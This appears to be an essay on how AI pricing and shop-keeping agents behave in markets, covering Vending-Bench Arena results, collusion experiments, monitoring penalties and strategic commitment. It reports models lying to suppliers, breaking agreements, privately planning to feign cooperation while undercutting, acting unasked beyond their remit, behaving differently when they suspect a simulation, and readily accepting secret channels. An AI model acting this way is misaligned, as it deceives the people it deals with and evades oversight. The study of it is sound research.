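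Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. When Opus 5 cut its own price to match, Sol asked the management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 then suggested that each agent sell different products so that they would not compete. It turned down another price floor, saying that the floor might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, though dividing up a market can violate the same law. Later it offered the others a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to appear cooperative and keep undercutting them on the most profitable products.

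TechFeed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. Opus 5 abandoned one deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both of its competitors. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers. Unlike Opus 4.6, it did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints that deserved one.

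These counts do not show how reliable each agent was, because they leave out how many deals each one made. An agent that broke eleven of twenty deals would be more reliable than one that broke both of its two. The counts also do not settle whether breaking agreements made agents more money. The agent that broke the most lost narrowly to one that broke far fewer, which counts against ruthlessness. But Kimi K3, which broke the fewest, ended with less than half as much money as either competitor, and at least one of the broken deals exposed it to losses. Its reliability may have hurt it, or it may just be a weaker trader.

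Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. The two findings can both be true, because Anthropic measured deception in a standard set of audits, whereas the Arena combined a profit motive with competitors and a management that did nothing. A company that picks a model because it did well in such an audit could still find that it lies in a price war.

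### Whether the worst-behaved agent earned most

In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three newer models, running each six times alone and then putting them together for four Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances:

| Model | Solo test | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
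| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, holds the solo record with $15,515. The three newer models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, so the supplier paid for its own mistake.

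The Arena results can be set beside each agent's conduct:

| Arena test | Competitors | Worst reported conduct | How that agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7: invented quotes, no refunds | Lost to GPT-5.5 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7, judging by April | Beat Opus 4.8 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | Fable 5: started every cartel | Last |
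| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Kimi K3 | Opus 5: 11 broken agreements | Second, by about $400 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 | No clear worst | – |

The worst-behaved agent lost to a better-behaved one in April, June and July. In May it beat a better-behaved agent, but that agent also kept paying fraudsters. These results mostly count against the idea that ruthlessness wins, but they don't show that honesty wins either, because the September winner kept goods without paying for them.

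Ruthlessness looks more successful in the solo scores. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 each held the record for a time, and all three deceived suppliers. They were also the most capable business agents of their time in other respects, so it is hard to say how much the deceit contributed. By September, deceit no longer set the leaders apart. Opus 5.5 used fake price histories but made less than Opus 5 and only about two thirds as much as GPT-6 Sol.

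The number of games is small. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four in September, but if three equally good agents played four games, one of them would win at least three about a third of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for GPT-6 Sol's wins because that model also had a large lead in the solo test. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 finished $400 apart, about 5% of the winner's balance, and the result could easily have gone the other way.

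No winner came close to taking over the market either. GPT-6 Sol ended the September games with 40% of the three agents' combined money, and the others had about 30% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration, applied to these balances instead of sales, comes to about 3,390, while three equal agents would score 3,333. It was higher in July, at about 3,680, mostly because Kimi K3 did badly. But the Arena is designed to show which agent earns more, and it can't show whether that agent would go on to dominate, because one machine and one year leave even a very successful agent little room to grow.

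### When agents suspect a simulation

The agents often wrote in their private reasoning that they were in a simulation, which could make their conduct worse. Fable 5, for instance, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. If an agent really believes that its lies can't harm anyone, they are closer to bluffs in poker than to fraud, and it might be honest with real suppliers.

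Suspicion can also make an agent behave better if it thinks the simulation might punish it. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 turned down one cartel because joining was "risky and probably against the rules". Another time, it noted that its competitors could report it for unfair behaviour, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. When it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so because of the possible consequences. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude because it put ethics and integrity above short-term gains.

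An agent that refuses to collude only because it fears a penalty should start colluding once it learns there isn't one. An agent could have learned this quickly in the July Arena, where management ignored every report.

The belief that nothing is real doesn't explain everything Fable 5 did. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, although a simulated insurer can't suffer any more than a simulated customer can. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do, which would be close to what Byrnes predicts about lying. A more innocent explanation is that bluffing about a competing quote is common in human bargaining and insurance fraud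 is plainly a crime, so a model that learned from human writing might treat the two differently without considering detection.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is not reassured by the fact that the business was simulated. People can tell a video game from real life, but he argues that nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. An agent that mistook real customers for simulated ones might treat them the way Fable 5 proposed to.

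The lack of enforcement limits the evidence, whatever the agents believed. The Arena's management did not penalize an agent even when a competitor caught and reported it. Competitors could stop dealing with that agent or cut their own prices, but they could not sue it or have it removed. Real businesses face lawsuits and regulators, and they may also lose trade when others learn that they don't keep their promises. Conditions in the Arena therefore favored ruthlessness more than most markets would, so its mediocre record there is stronger evidence against its effectiveness.

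### Real shops

Agents that ran real shops have mostly had the opposite problem. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs set up Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Anthropic wanted to see how well the results of the original Vending-Bench carried over to the physical world. Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the agent's instructions, which included "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions suggested doing this by stocking popular products from wholesalers, which is much milder than "whatever it takes".

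Claudius's shop lost money at first. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Anthropic's staff goaded Claudius into steep discounts. Claudius also stocked engraved tungsten cubes and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It could have avoided these losses without being ruthless, by refusing customers' requests as honest shopkeepers routinely do.

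A later trial, in December 2025, went worse. Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* put a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices, run by an AI agent with $1,000 to start and a second agent acting as chief executive. Futurism reports that the kiosk's agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that the journalists had deliberately manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, which the second agent evidently did not prevent.

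GPT-5.1 showed the same weakness in the simulations. Andon Labs judged that it trusted its suppliers too much, and it once paid one that had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each, which would earn only ten cents a can even at the $2.50 that Opus 4.6's cartel charged. Together with Opus 4.8's payments to fraudsters, these cases suggest that gullibility is a more serious handicap than honesty. The two are easy to confuse in a ranking of models, because a gullible agent and an honest one may both pay refunds and accept a supplier's asking price. But an honest agent can still check whether the refund is due and whether the supplier exists.

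Real customers are also harder to deal with than simulated ones. The simulated customers in the Arena mostly look for the lowest price, whereas Anthropic's staff and the journalists could argue with the agent and invent new tricks when the old ones failed. They were probably more determined than ordinary shoppers, because part of the fun was seeing what the agent would fall for. Andon Labs had installed seven machines by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), all in the offices of AI companies or related businesses. Customers could message the agents to request products, and the agents made every business decision, including what to stock and how much to charge.

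Andon Labs has since given an agent a shop that is open to the public. In 2026 it signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude and manages two human employees. By September the shop was losing money fast, and a visitor found no customers and nothing useful to buy. The rent alone would use up $100,000 in just over 13 months. Observer notes that the founders did not open the shop for its retail margins, but the losses show that a high score in a simulated year is a long way from a profitable business. Luna first has to find something that people in the neighbourhood want to buy, and lying to suppliers would not help with that.

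## Price agreements among AI agents

Rivals collude when they keep prices high through strategies that punish any firm that undercuts the others. Collusion is explicit if they agree to it in words, as the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena did by email. It is tacit if each firm works out for itself that undercutting would start a price war.

In the example market, two ordinary firms make 30 units each, charge 40 and earn 900 each. If they form a cartel and together make 45 units, as a monopolist would, the price rises to 55 and each firm sells 22.5 units at a profit of 45 per unit, earning 1,012.5. Customers' surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 787.5, from 1,800 to 1,012.5. The two firms together gain only 225.

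Each member of the cartel acts as if it put a weight w of 1 on its rival's profit and 0 on its customers' losses. Even an agent that cares about nobody can behave this way, because sparing the rival is profitable. A cartel is ruthless only towards customers, so it is a poor way to gain dominance. Both firms keep half the sales, and the concentration index stays at 5,000. A cartel can even keep a weak competitor in business, since a firm with costs of 50 a unit would lose money at a price of 40 but make money at 55.

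Cartels that divide up products are a partial exception. If two firms that sell the same two products agree to sell one each, each firm can still have half of total sales, but the index for each product rises to 10,000.

### When a cartel holds

Each member has a reason to cheat. If one firm makes 22.5 units, its rival earns the most by making (90 − 22.5) ÷ 2 = 33.75. The price then falls to 43.75, and the cheating firm earns about 1,139 while the loyal firm earns about 759.

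Now suppose that after any cheating both firms go back to 30 units for good. The cheat gains about 126.6 once and then loses 112.5 in every later period. Let δ be what a firm thinks a dollar in the next period is worth today. All the later losses together are worth 112.5 × δ ÷ (1 − δ), so cheating does not pay if

δ ≥ (1,139 − 1,012.5) ÷ (1,139 − 900) = 9/17, or about 0.53

Most firms are patient enough for this. If a firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents and changes its output every day, its daily δ is about 0.9997.

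Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a condition of the same form for firms that set prices, and extend it to firms that might miss cheating. With their formula, the threshold in the example market rises from 0.53 to 0.69 if the rival notices cheating half the time, and to 0.92 if it notices one time in ten. More competitors also make a cartel harder to sustain, because each member's share of the cartel profit shrinks and cheating becomes relatively more profitable. The threshold is 0.57 with three firms, 0.64 with five and 0.75 with ten.

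A firm that adjusts daily would easily pass all these thresholds, so the theory allows collusion in many markets. It also allows competition in those markets, because two firms that always make 30 units are in equilibrium too. Researchers have to run AI agents to find out which outcome the agents settle on.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs set prices against each other using Q-learning. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been in each situation and gradually favoured the best. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, although nobody had programmed them to collude. This took an enormous amount of training, which few real markets would allow.

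In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices using only written instructions and a record of past periods. The models kept prices above the competitive level under several wordings of the instructions.

In both studies, the sellers were nearly identical. Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion would survive among sellers that differed. A copy of an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, ran each seller. The product cost 1 to make, and customers moved gradually towards the cheaper seller. Two competing sellers should have charged about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92, but the agents did not know this and had to learn from results. The researchers instructed each agent how much to value future profit, with a δ of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones. A run ended when prices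 had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The averages below come from ten runs each.

| Sellers | Price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
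| Patient agent and Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices. In one typical run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own price at 1.60 and didn't respond to the rival's attempts to lead prices up, so the rival undercut it at 1.55. Q-learners kept switching between prices, and the language model eventually stopped trying to keep prices stable. A difference in model size did not lower prices, because the larger model set a high price early and the smaller one learned to follow it.

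The effect of adding sellers is weaker than the table suggests. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Five agents therefore ended about 15% above the competitive level, not the 3% implied by the two-seller benchmark. The three agents at 2.00 were charging exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge.

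Some evidence from real markets suggests that similarity between sellers matters. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

### Holding back output

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested language models in a market like the example, where firms choose how much to produce. The firms also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs. Two agents running on GPT-4, now an old model, played nine games of 300 periods. They produced as little as half the competitive output, and average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the competitive price.

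Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents deliberately limited their output. The agents' investment was close to the best possible, which suggests that they understood the market. This is weak evidence, because the best choice was always to invest the maximum allowed, which is much easier to discover than the best output. A better argument is that GPT-4 reached the competitive output in all three runs against an opponent that always produced that amount, and in all three against one that maximised its current profit, but produced much less against a copy of itself. However, a learning opponent is harder to predict than a fixed one, so both agents might keep their output low because neither experiments enough to discover that producing more would be more profitable.

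In a second market, five firms started with 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5% of sales. The four largest held back output, and prices rose to between 12% and 32% above the competitive level. The smallest firm produced more than its competitive output, sold it at the higher price, and at times earned over twice its competitive profit. The concentration index for this market starts at 2,500. It would fall to about 2,350 if the four large firms cut output by a fifth and the smallest raised its own by half, so this kind of collusion makes a market slightly less concentrated.

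Deshpande and Jacobson then replaced the largest firms' agents with programs that always chose the most profitable output given what the other firms had produced in the previous period. Replacing the top two firms' agents brought prices down almost to the competitive level, although the researchers ran each version only three times. A regulator could in theory impose this rule on dominant firms, but it would need to know their costs and demand well enough to check compliance.

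### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Two sellers may charge a high price because each expects the other to punish a cut, or because neither has understood the market. Their prices alone don't reveal which. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, designed a test that distinguishes these two cases. They copy a running simulation and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. Both versions use the same random draws as far as possible, so later differences between them come mainly from the cut.

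When both sellers charge the same price, the test forces one to cut it, for example from 1.81 to 1.63, and measures how much of the cut the rival matches in the next period. Even a seller that cares only about current profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment. The behavior counts as collusion only if the cut also loses money for the seller that made it. As a check, Tran and Yu ran the test on Q-learners, which responded by cutting their own prices 1.3 times as much.

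Nine language model agents set prices from written instructions alone, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched 10% cuts in full, but its prices resembled a cartel's in only two of eight sessions. Many of the others seemed to follow fixed rules. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should have made no real difference to the sellers. Most of the open models they tested nevertheless ended up at a different price relative to costs, apparently because they were reacting to the size of the numbers.

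The agents' explanations were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and other agents in up to 16% of theirs, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. So although Keppo and colleagues' patient agents also wrote about avoiding price wars, that does not establish that they would have started one.

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of opponent. Models trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed amount to their cost, which put their prices near the competitive level. Models trained against a program that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but never learned to punish price cuts. Models trained against a program that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The second and third kinds of model both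 charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But a 10% price cut was profitable against the second kind, which had only learned to avoid punishment, and unprofitable against the third, which matched cuts.

Even the cartels that punished cheating were fragile. Only four of nine training runs against the cheating program produced such a cartel, and price cuts of 5% or less were still profitable. The models almost never tried a real price war, although it would have stopped the cheating. Larger models may be better at punishing cheating, and Tran and Yu tested few leading models. Their test could also miss a seller that tolerates one price cut but punishes repeated cuts.

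GPT-5-mini, which Keppo and colleagues used to check their results, clearly misread the market. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price of 1.92. By the experiment's demand formula, each earned only about 7% more than it would have under competition, while in a well-run cartel each would have earned about 50% more. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, barely above cost. By the same formula, either could have immediately earned about three times as much by raising its price to about 1.33, even if the other had stayed at 1.05.

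An aggressive newcomer can do well among agents that have misread their market, but badly among agents that are really colluding. If a firm in the example market makes 22.5 units out of habit and never responds, its rival can make 33.75 and earn 1,139 in every period while the first firm earns 759. The rival ends up with 60% of sales, and the index rises to 5,200. If the first firm punishes the move instead, the rival profits from it once and then loses money. As with any price cut, the move would not require ruthlessness.

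Tran and Yu note that the two problems call for different remedies. To break a real cartel, a regulator can make cheating harder to notice, bring in more sellers, or fine the members more than they gain. Fines would do little about a mistake sellers don't know they are making, and hiding information could confuse them further. Better testing or a competent rival would help correct it. More capable models may also correct the mistake without regulators' help, but they may be better at punishing cheaters too. GPT-5.2 was one of the most capable pricing agents Tran and Yu tested, and the only one that enforced anything without being trained or told to.

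### How companies set up their agents

The same model can set high or low prices depending on the information its owner gives it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two set-ups in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. In the first, the agent chose a price every period after reading the full record, including its rival's past prices. In the second, it received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and chose the probability of charging each price until the next summary.

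Customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the first set-up and 95% when both used the second. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market where customers respond more gradually. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive level, as did replacing the full record with a summary.

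A company may choose the second set-up simply because it needs fewer calls to an expensive model. Agents using it with updates every 25 periods also took 71% to 72% of the profit over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. So a company may gain from adopting AI pricing even if prices don't rise.

But hiding prices doesn't always protect customers. In one run, an agent with the full record faced an agent that set probabilities every period and could not see its rival's price. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest", because one seller holds up the price and the other collects most of the customers just below it. The second agent took 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods. With prices visible, its share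 was 66% and the market price was higher.

High prices can therefore go with very unequal profits, unlike in the example cartel. In another run, with agents based on GPT-5.6 Terra, one seller took 96% of the profit while prices stayed near the ceiling. The concentration index would be about 9,230 if applied to profits instead of sales. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that AI pricing could produce a dominant firm, but it comes from a single run, and the side that benefited varied between pairings. In one run, four agents that all had the full record held the highest possible price and divided the profit equally.

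Bichler and colleagues avoid calling any of this collusion. Under some of the high-price patterns, a seller may have an easy way to earn more, and the researchers did not test whether the other agents would punish a seller that tried it.

### Published rules and fines

The simplest way to stop agents from colluding is to instruct them not to. When Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction to GPT-5-mini's prompt, the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. That was below the competitive price of 1.47, which was good for customers but left the sellers with almost no profit. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms have little reason to add the instruction, and a regulator might be unable to check whether they had.

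Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, got a different result from a written ban. They studied two firms selling two products, a market in which earlier language model agents had divided the products between them without communicating. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. There were 90 runs under each of these conditions:

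- The agents had no rules against collusion.
- Their prompts contained a written ban on collusion and market division.
- A monitoring program enforced published rules with penalties.

The monitoring program examined output, prices and market shares after every round. If it found signs that the firms were dividing the market, it could warn a firm, then fine it, then suspend it. A firm could return to good standing by behaving well or when its penalty expired. The program could apply only penalties listed in the published rules, and it recorded every step in a permanent log. Before each decision, agents received a notice of their current status and how to improve it, but nobody directly changed the output they chose.

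The reasoning behind the penalties is that collusion stops paying once

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the example market, the cartel earns each firm an extra 112.5 per period. If the monitor catches a cartel in one period out of four, a penalty of 450 would cancel the gain.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each product's market became, compared with the competitive outcome. Penalties lowered the average score from 3.1 to 1.8, a large difference of 1.28 standard deviations. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% (45 runs) to 5.6% (5 runs). The written ban alone produced no reliable improvement.

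It isn't clear why a written ban worked for Keppo and colleagues but failed here. One possible reason is that a seller told not to collude on price has an obvious way to comply by charging less. But a firm may not recognise that it is dividing the market, because it has an honest reason to specialise in a product it makes more cheaply than its rival.

Enforcement was also easier than it would be for a real regulator, because the monitor saw every firm's output, which real cartels try to hide, and the researchers could calculate what competition would have looked like. The score relied on the same kind of evidence as the monitor, so a firm that learned to avoid detection would have improved its score whether or not customers benefited. Because the notices and penalties came together, some of the effect may have come from the regular reminders rather than the penalties.

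### What price-fixing law covers

The monitor in that experiment could fine firms for dividing the market without asking whether they had agreed to do it, which price-fixing law generally doesn't allow. Tran and Yu note that competition law targets agreements between people and may not reach tacit collusion. Suppose two agents each notice that price cuts lead to price wars, and both settle at 55. Customers lose just as much as if two managers had agreed by email to charge that price. The managers' emails would be evidence of a cartel, but the agents may not have made any agreement.

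The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena would be easier to prosecute, because agents proposed prices to each other in writing. In most of the pricing experiments, agents could not communicate and saw only market results. A private channel would make explicit agreements easier to hide. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret way to communicate with an ally during games and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two refused, but often accepted the same tool when the offer described it neutrally. These were games, not markets, but the result suggests that agents would not reliably turn down a private channel.

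Lawmakers could close the gap by banning tacit collusion itself, but the conduct that enforces it is hard to distinguish from competition. When one shop cuts its price and another matches it, customers benefit, so a ban on matching would protect high prices. But the threat of matching also deters the first shop from cutting. Tran and Yu's test distinguishes collusion from competition by measuring whether a seller responds more strongly than its current profit would justify. A court could not easily run this test on a human manager, but a company could copy an AI agent into a simulated market and test it there. The test would work best if the agent behaved the same way in the simulation as in its real business.

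Regulators can also restrict the information that makes coordination possible. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms. They see support for this approach in their own experiment, where the price fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent could not see its rival's past prices. With GPT-5-mini, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 57% to 42%.

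Restricting private data would do less in online retail, where anyone can see a competitor's prices on its website. The agents in these experiments reached their high prices using that kind of information and their own sales and profits. A senior Justice Department official, quoted by Keppo and colleagues, has warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". If those cartels relied only on public prices, a rule against sharing private data would not affect them.

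## When aggression pays

A cartel raises all its members' profits, so it cannot put one of them ahead of the rest. Indifference to a rival's losses gives a firm no advantage either, because ordinary firms already ignore those losses. The example market has nobody to deceive and no contract to break, so a ruthless agent makes the same 30 units as any other profit-seeker and earns the same profit of 900.

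### A firm that will not back down

A firm can earn more than 900 if it gets its rival to produce less. An aggressor, which is committed to maximising its own profit minus its rival's, does exactly that. In the example market, the difference between the two profits is

own output × (90 − own output) − rival's output × (90 − rival's output)

The aggressor controls only the first half of this expression. That half is largest when the aggressor makes 45 units, so it makes 45 whatever its rival does. An ordinary rival that expects this does best to make (90 − 45) ÷ 2 = 22.5 units. The price is then 32.5, and each unit sells for 22.5 more than it costs. The table shows what each type of firm earns.

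| | Against an ordinary firm | Against an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 900 | 506.25 |
| Aggressor | 1,012.5 | 0 |

The aggressor earns more than a firm that cares only about profit. Committing to 45 units is also the most profitable choice against a rival that adapts, since a firm that committed to 40 or 50 would earn only 1,000.

The aggressor's advantage depends on being committed to its output. Once the rival has cut back to 22.5 units, the aggressor could earn about 1,139 by making only 33.75. If it were free to do this, it would, the rival would expect it to, and both would end up at 30. The firm therefore gains by giving up options, whereas Hendrycks expects agents with more options to do better.

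Against an ordinary firm, the aggressor gets two thirds of sales, and the concentration index rises from 5,000 to about 5,556. But at least while the rival stays in business, the price falls from 40 to 32.5, and customers gain about 478, more than the 281 the two firms lose between them.

Aggression raises concentration more when the aggressor has more rivals. Ten ordinary firms would each earn about 67. If one of them committed to producing 45 units, each of the other nine would do best by producing 4.5. The aggressor would earn 202.5, three times as much as before, and have 53% of sales. The index would rise from 1,000 to about 3,020.

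Two aggressive firms in the same market produce 90 units between them, which pushes the price down to cost and leaves both with no profit. This is the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. If the firms must decide without seeing each other's choice, committing raises a firm's expected profit only if the chance that the other also commits is below 2 in 11, or about 18%. If one commits first and the other sees it, the second does better to back down and earn 506.25 than to commit too and earn nothing. Each firm therefore has a reason to commit first, even before it knows much about the market or its rival.

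### Owners who pay for sales

A firm that wants profit can commit itself to acting aggressively by putting someone else in charge. In *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1989), a reprint of a 1985 paper, the economist John Vickers argues that firms that aim to maximise profit do not necessarily earn the most. He quotes Thomas Schelling, who observed that extortionists use thugs or sadists to collect their money because a threat is more believable from someone who doesn't mind carrying it out.

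Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out which contracts owners would choose for their managers. In their model, each owner rewards a manager for a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers see each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce. A manager rewarded for sales acts as if production cost less than it does, and so produces more.

Suppose one owner in the example market does this while the other asks only for profit. The best contract makes the manager treat each unit as 22.5 cheaper than it is. The manager then makes 45 units, the rival cuts output to 22.5, and the owner earns 1,012.5, just as an aggressor would. If both owners can write such contracts, each chooses a milder one that makes the manager treat each unit as 18 cheaper. Both firms make 36 units, the price falls to 28, and each owner earns 648.

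| | Other owner rewards profit only | Other owner also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| Owner rewards profit only | 900 | 576 |
| Owner also rewards sales | 1,008 | 648 |

With this milder contract, each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from Chicken because a manager with a sales bonus still cuts output when the rival expands, so a clash between two such managers costs less than a clash between two aggressors. Each firm keeps half the market, and their customers benefit most.

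Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion fades as the number of firms grows. In the example market, the imaginary discount falls from 18 with two firms to about 8 with ten. But owners lose a larger share of their profit with ten firms than with two. When all ten owners reward sales, each earns about 8 instead of 67.

The result reverses when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price rather than output. A firm that commits to a low price provokes its rival into cutting prices too, so it does better to commit visibly to a high price, which encourages the rival to raise its own. Fershtman and Judd find that owners would therefore penalise managers for sales. The outcome is closer to a cartel, without any agreement between the firms. This matters for AI agents because setting prices is one of the first jobs companies are likely to give them.

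Both results require rivals to know the manager's contract. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's incentives eventually from their behavior. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) cites Katz's 1991 concern that an owner can announce one set of incentives and pay the manager according to another. If rivals suspect this, they have no reason to back down.

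### What AI agents would change

An owner who wants an aggressive human manager has to find one or write a contract that produces one. Conitzer (2019) points out in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that somebody has to choose an AI agent's objective anyway. An owner could in principle give the agent the aggressor's objective directly. The race to the bottom that Hadfield and Koh warn of would then resemble the fall from 900 to 648.

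An aggressive objective might be profitable even if rivals can't see it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies firms that use learning algorithms to choose their output. Each firm tells its algorithm what production costs, and the algorithm adjusts output until no single fixed choice would have done much better. A firm can gain by telling its algorithm that costs are lower than they are. The algorithm then overproduces, and the rival's algorithm learns to produce less. In the paper's example, each firm earns 1/36 if both report their true costs. If only one firm understates its costs, it earns 1/32, or 12.5% more. If both do, each earns 1/50, or 28% less than with true reports.

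A firm in this setting lies only to its own software and doesn't deceive competitors or publish threats. The rival's software gives way because it responds to results, whatever caused them. A human rival might notice and refuse to give way.

Kolumbus and Nisan also find cases in which the firm with lower costs drives the other out. Suppose one firm in the example market has costs of 10 per unit and the other 50. With honest reports, the efficient firm produces about 43 units and the other about 3, at a price of 53. If the efficient firm tells its algorithm that production is free, the algorithm produces 50 units. The price falls to 50, the other firm can no longer make money, and its algorithm learns to produce nothing. The efficient firm's true profit rises from about 1,878 to 2,000. If it then went back to honest reports, its price would rise toward the monopoly price of 55, and the other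 firm could profitably return.

AI agents might also be able to read each other's programs. Hadfield and Koh note that this would let agents commit in ways that people can't. An agent could show a rival the code that makes it produce 45 units whatever the rival does, or code that cooperates with anyone who cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews this research and finds the early constructions brittle because they required the two programs to match exactly. It also cites a result that being able to simulate each other sometimes lets agents make new threats, which leaves everyone worse off.

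Reading the code of today's agents would reveal little about their aims. Hadfield and Koh stress that machine learning usually leaves an agent's goals opaque, even to its developers. A rival could read the written instructions, but a model might not follow them, and its owner could replace them the next day. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives owners a reason to hand over control. For a company, giving up control is a large drawback to accept for an extra 112.5 in profit. An agent that its owner can't stop will also keep making 45 units after the market changes or a second aggressor appears.

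Commitment can support fair dealing as well as aggression. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person, apparently because the program kept them from reacting in anger. The same review cites other work in which delegation made people more selfish. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hackers can bind themselves to restore a victim's data after payment, because victims can then trust the promise.

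Some agents that look aggressive are only faster than their rivals. Bichler and colleagues found that language models gained an advantage by undercutting standard pricing algorithms, but that this advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Pairs of these better-informed algorithms reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000. The language models profited because their rivals learned slowly, and a less ruthless but equally quick agent could presumably have undercut those rivals too.

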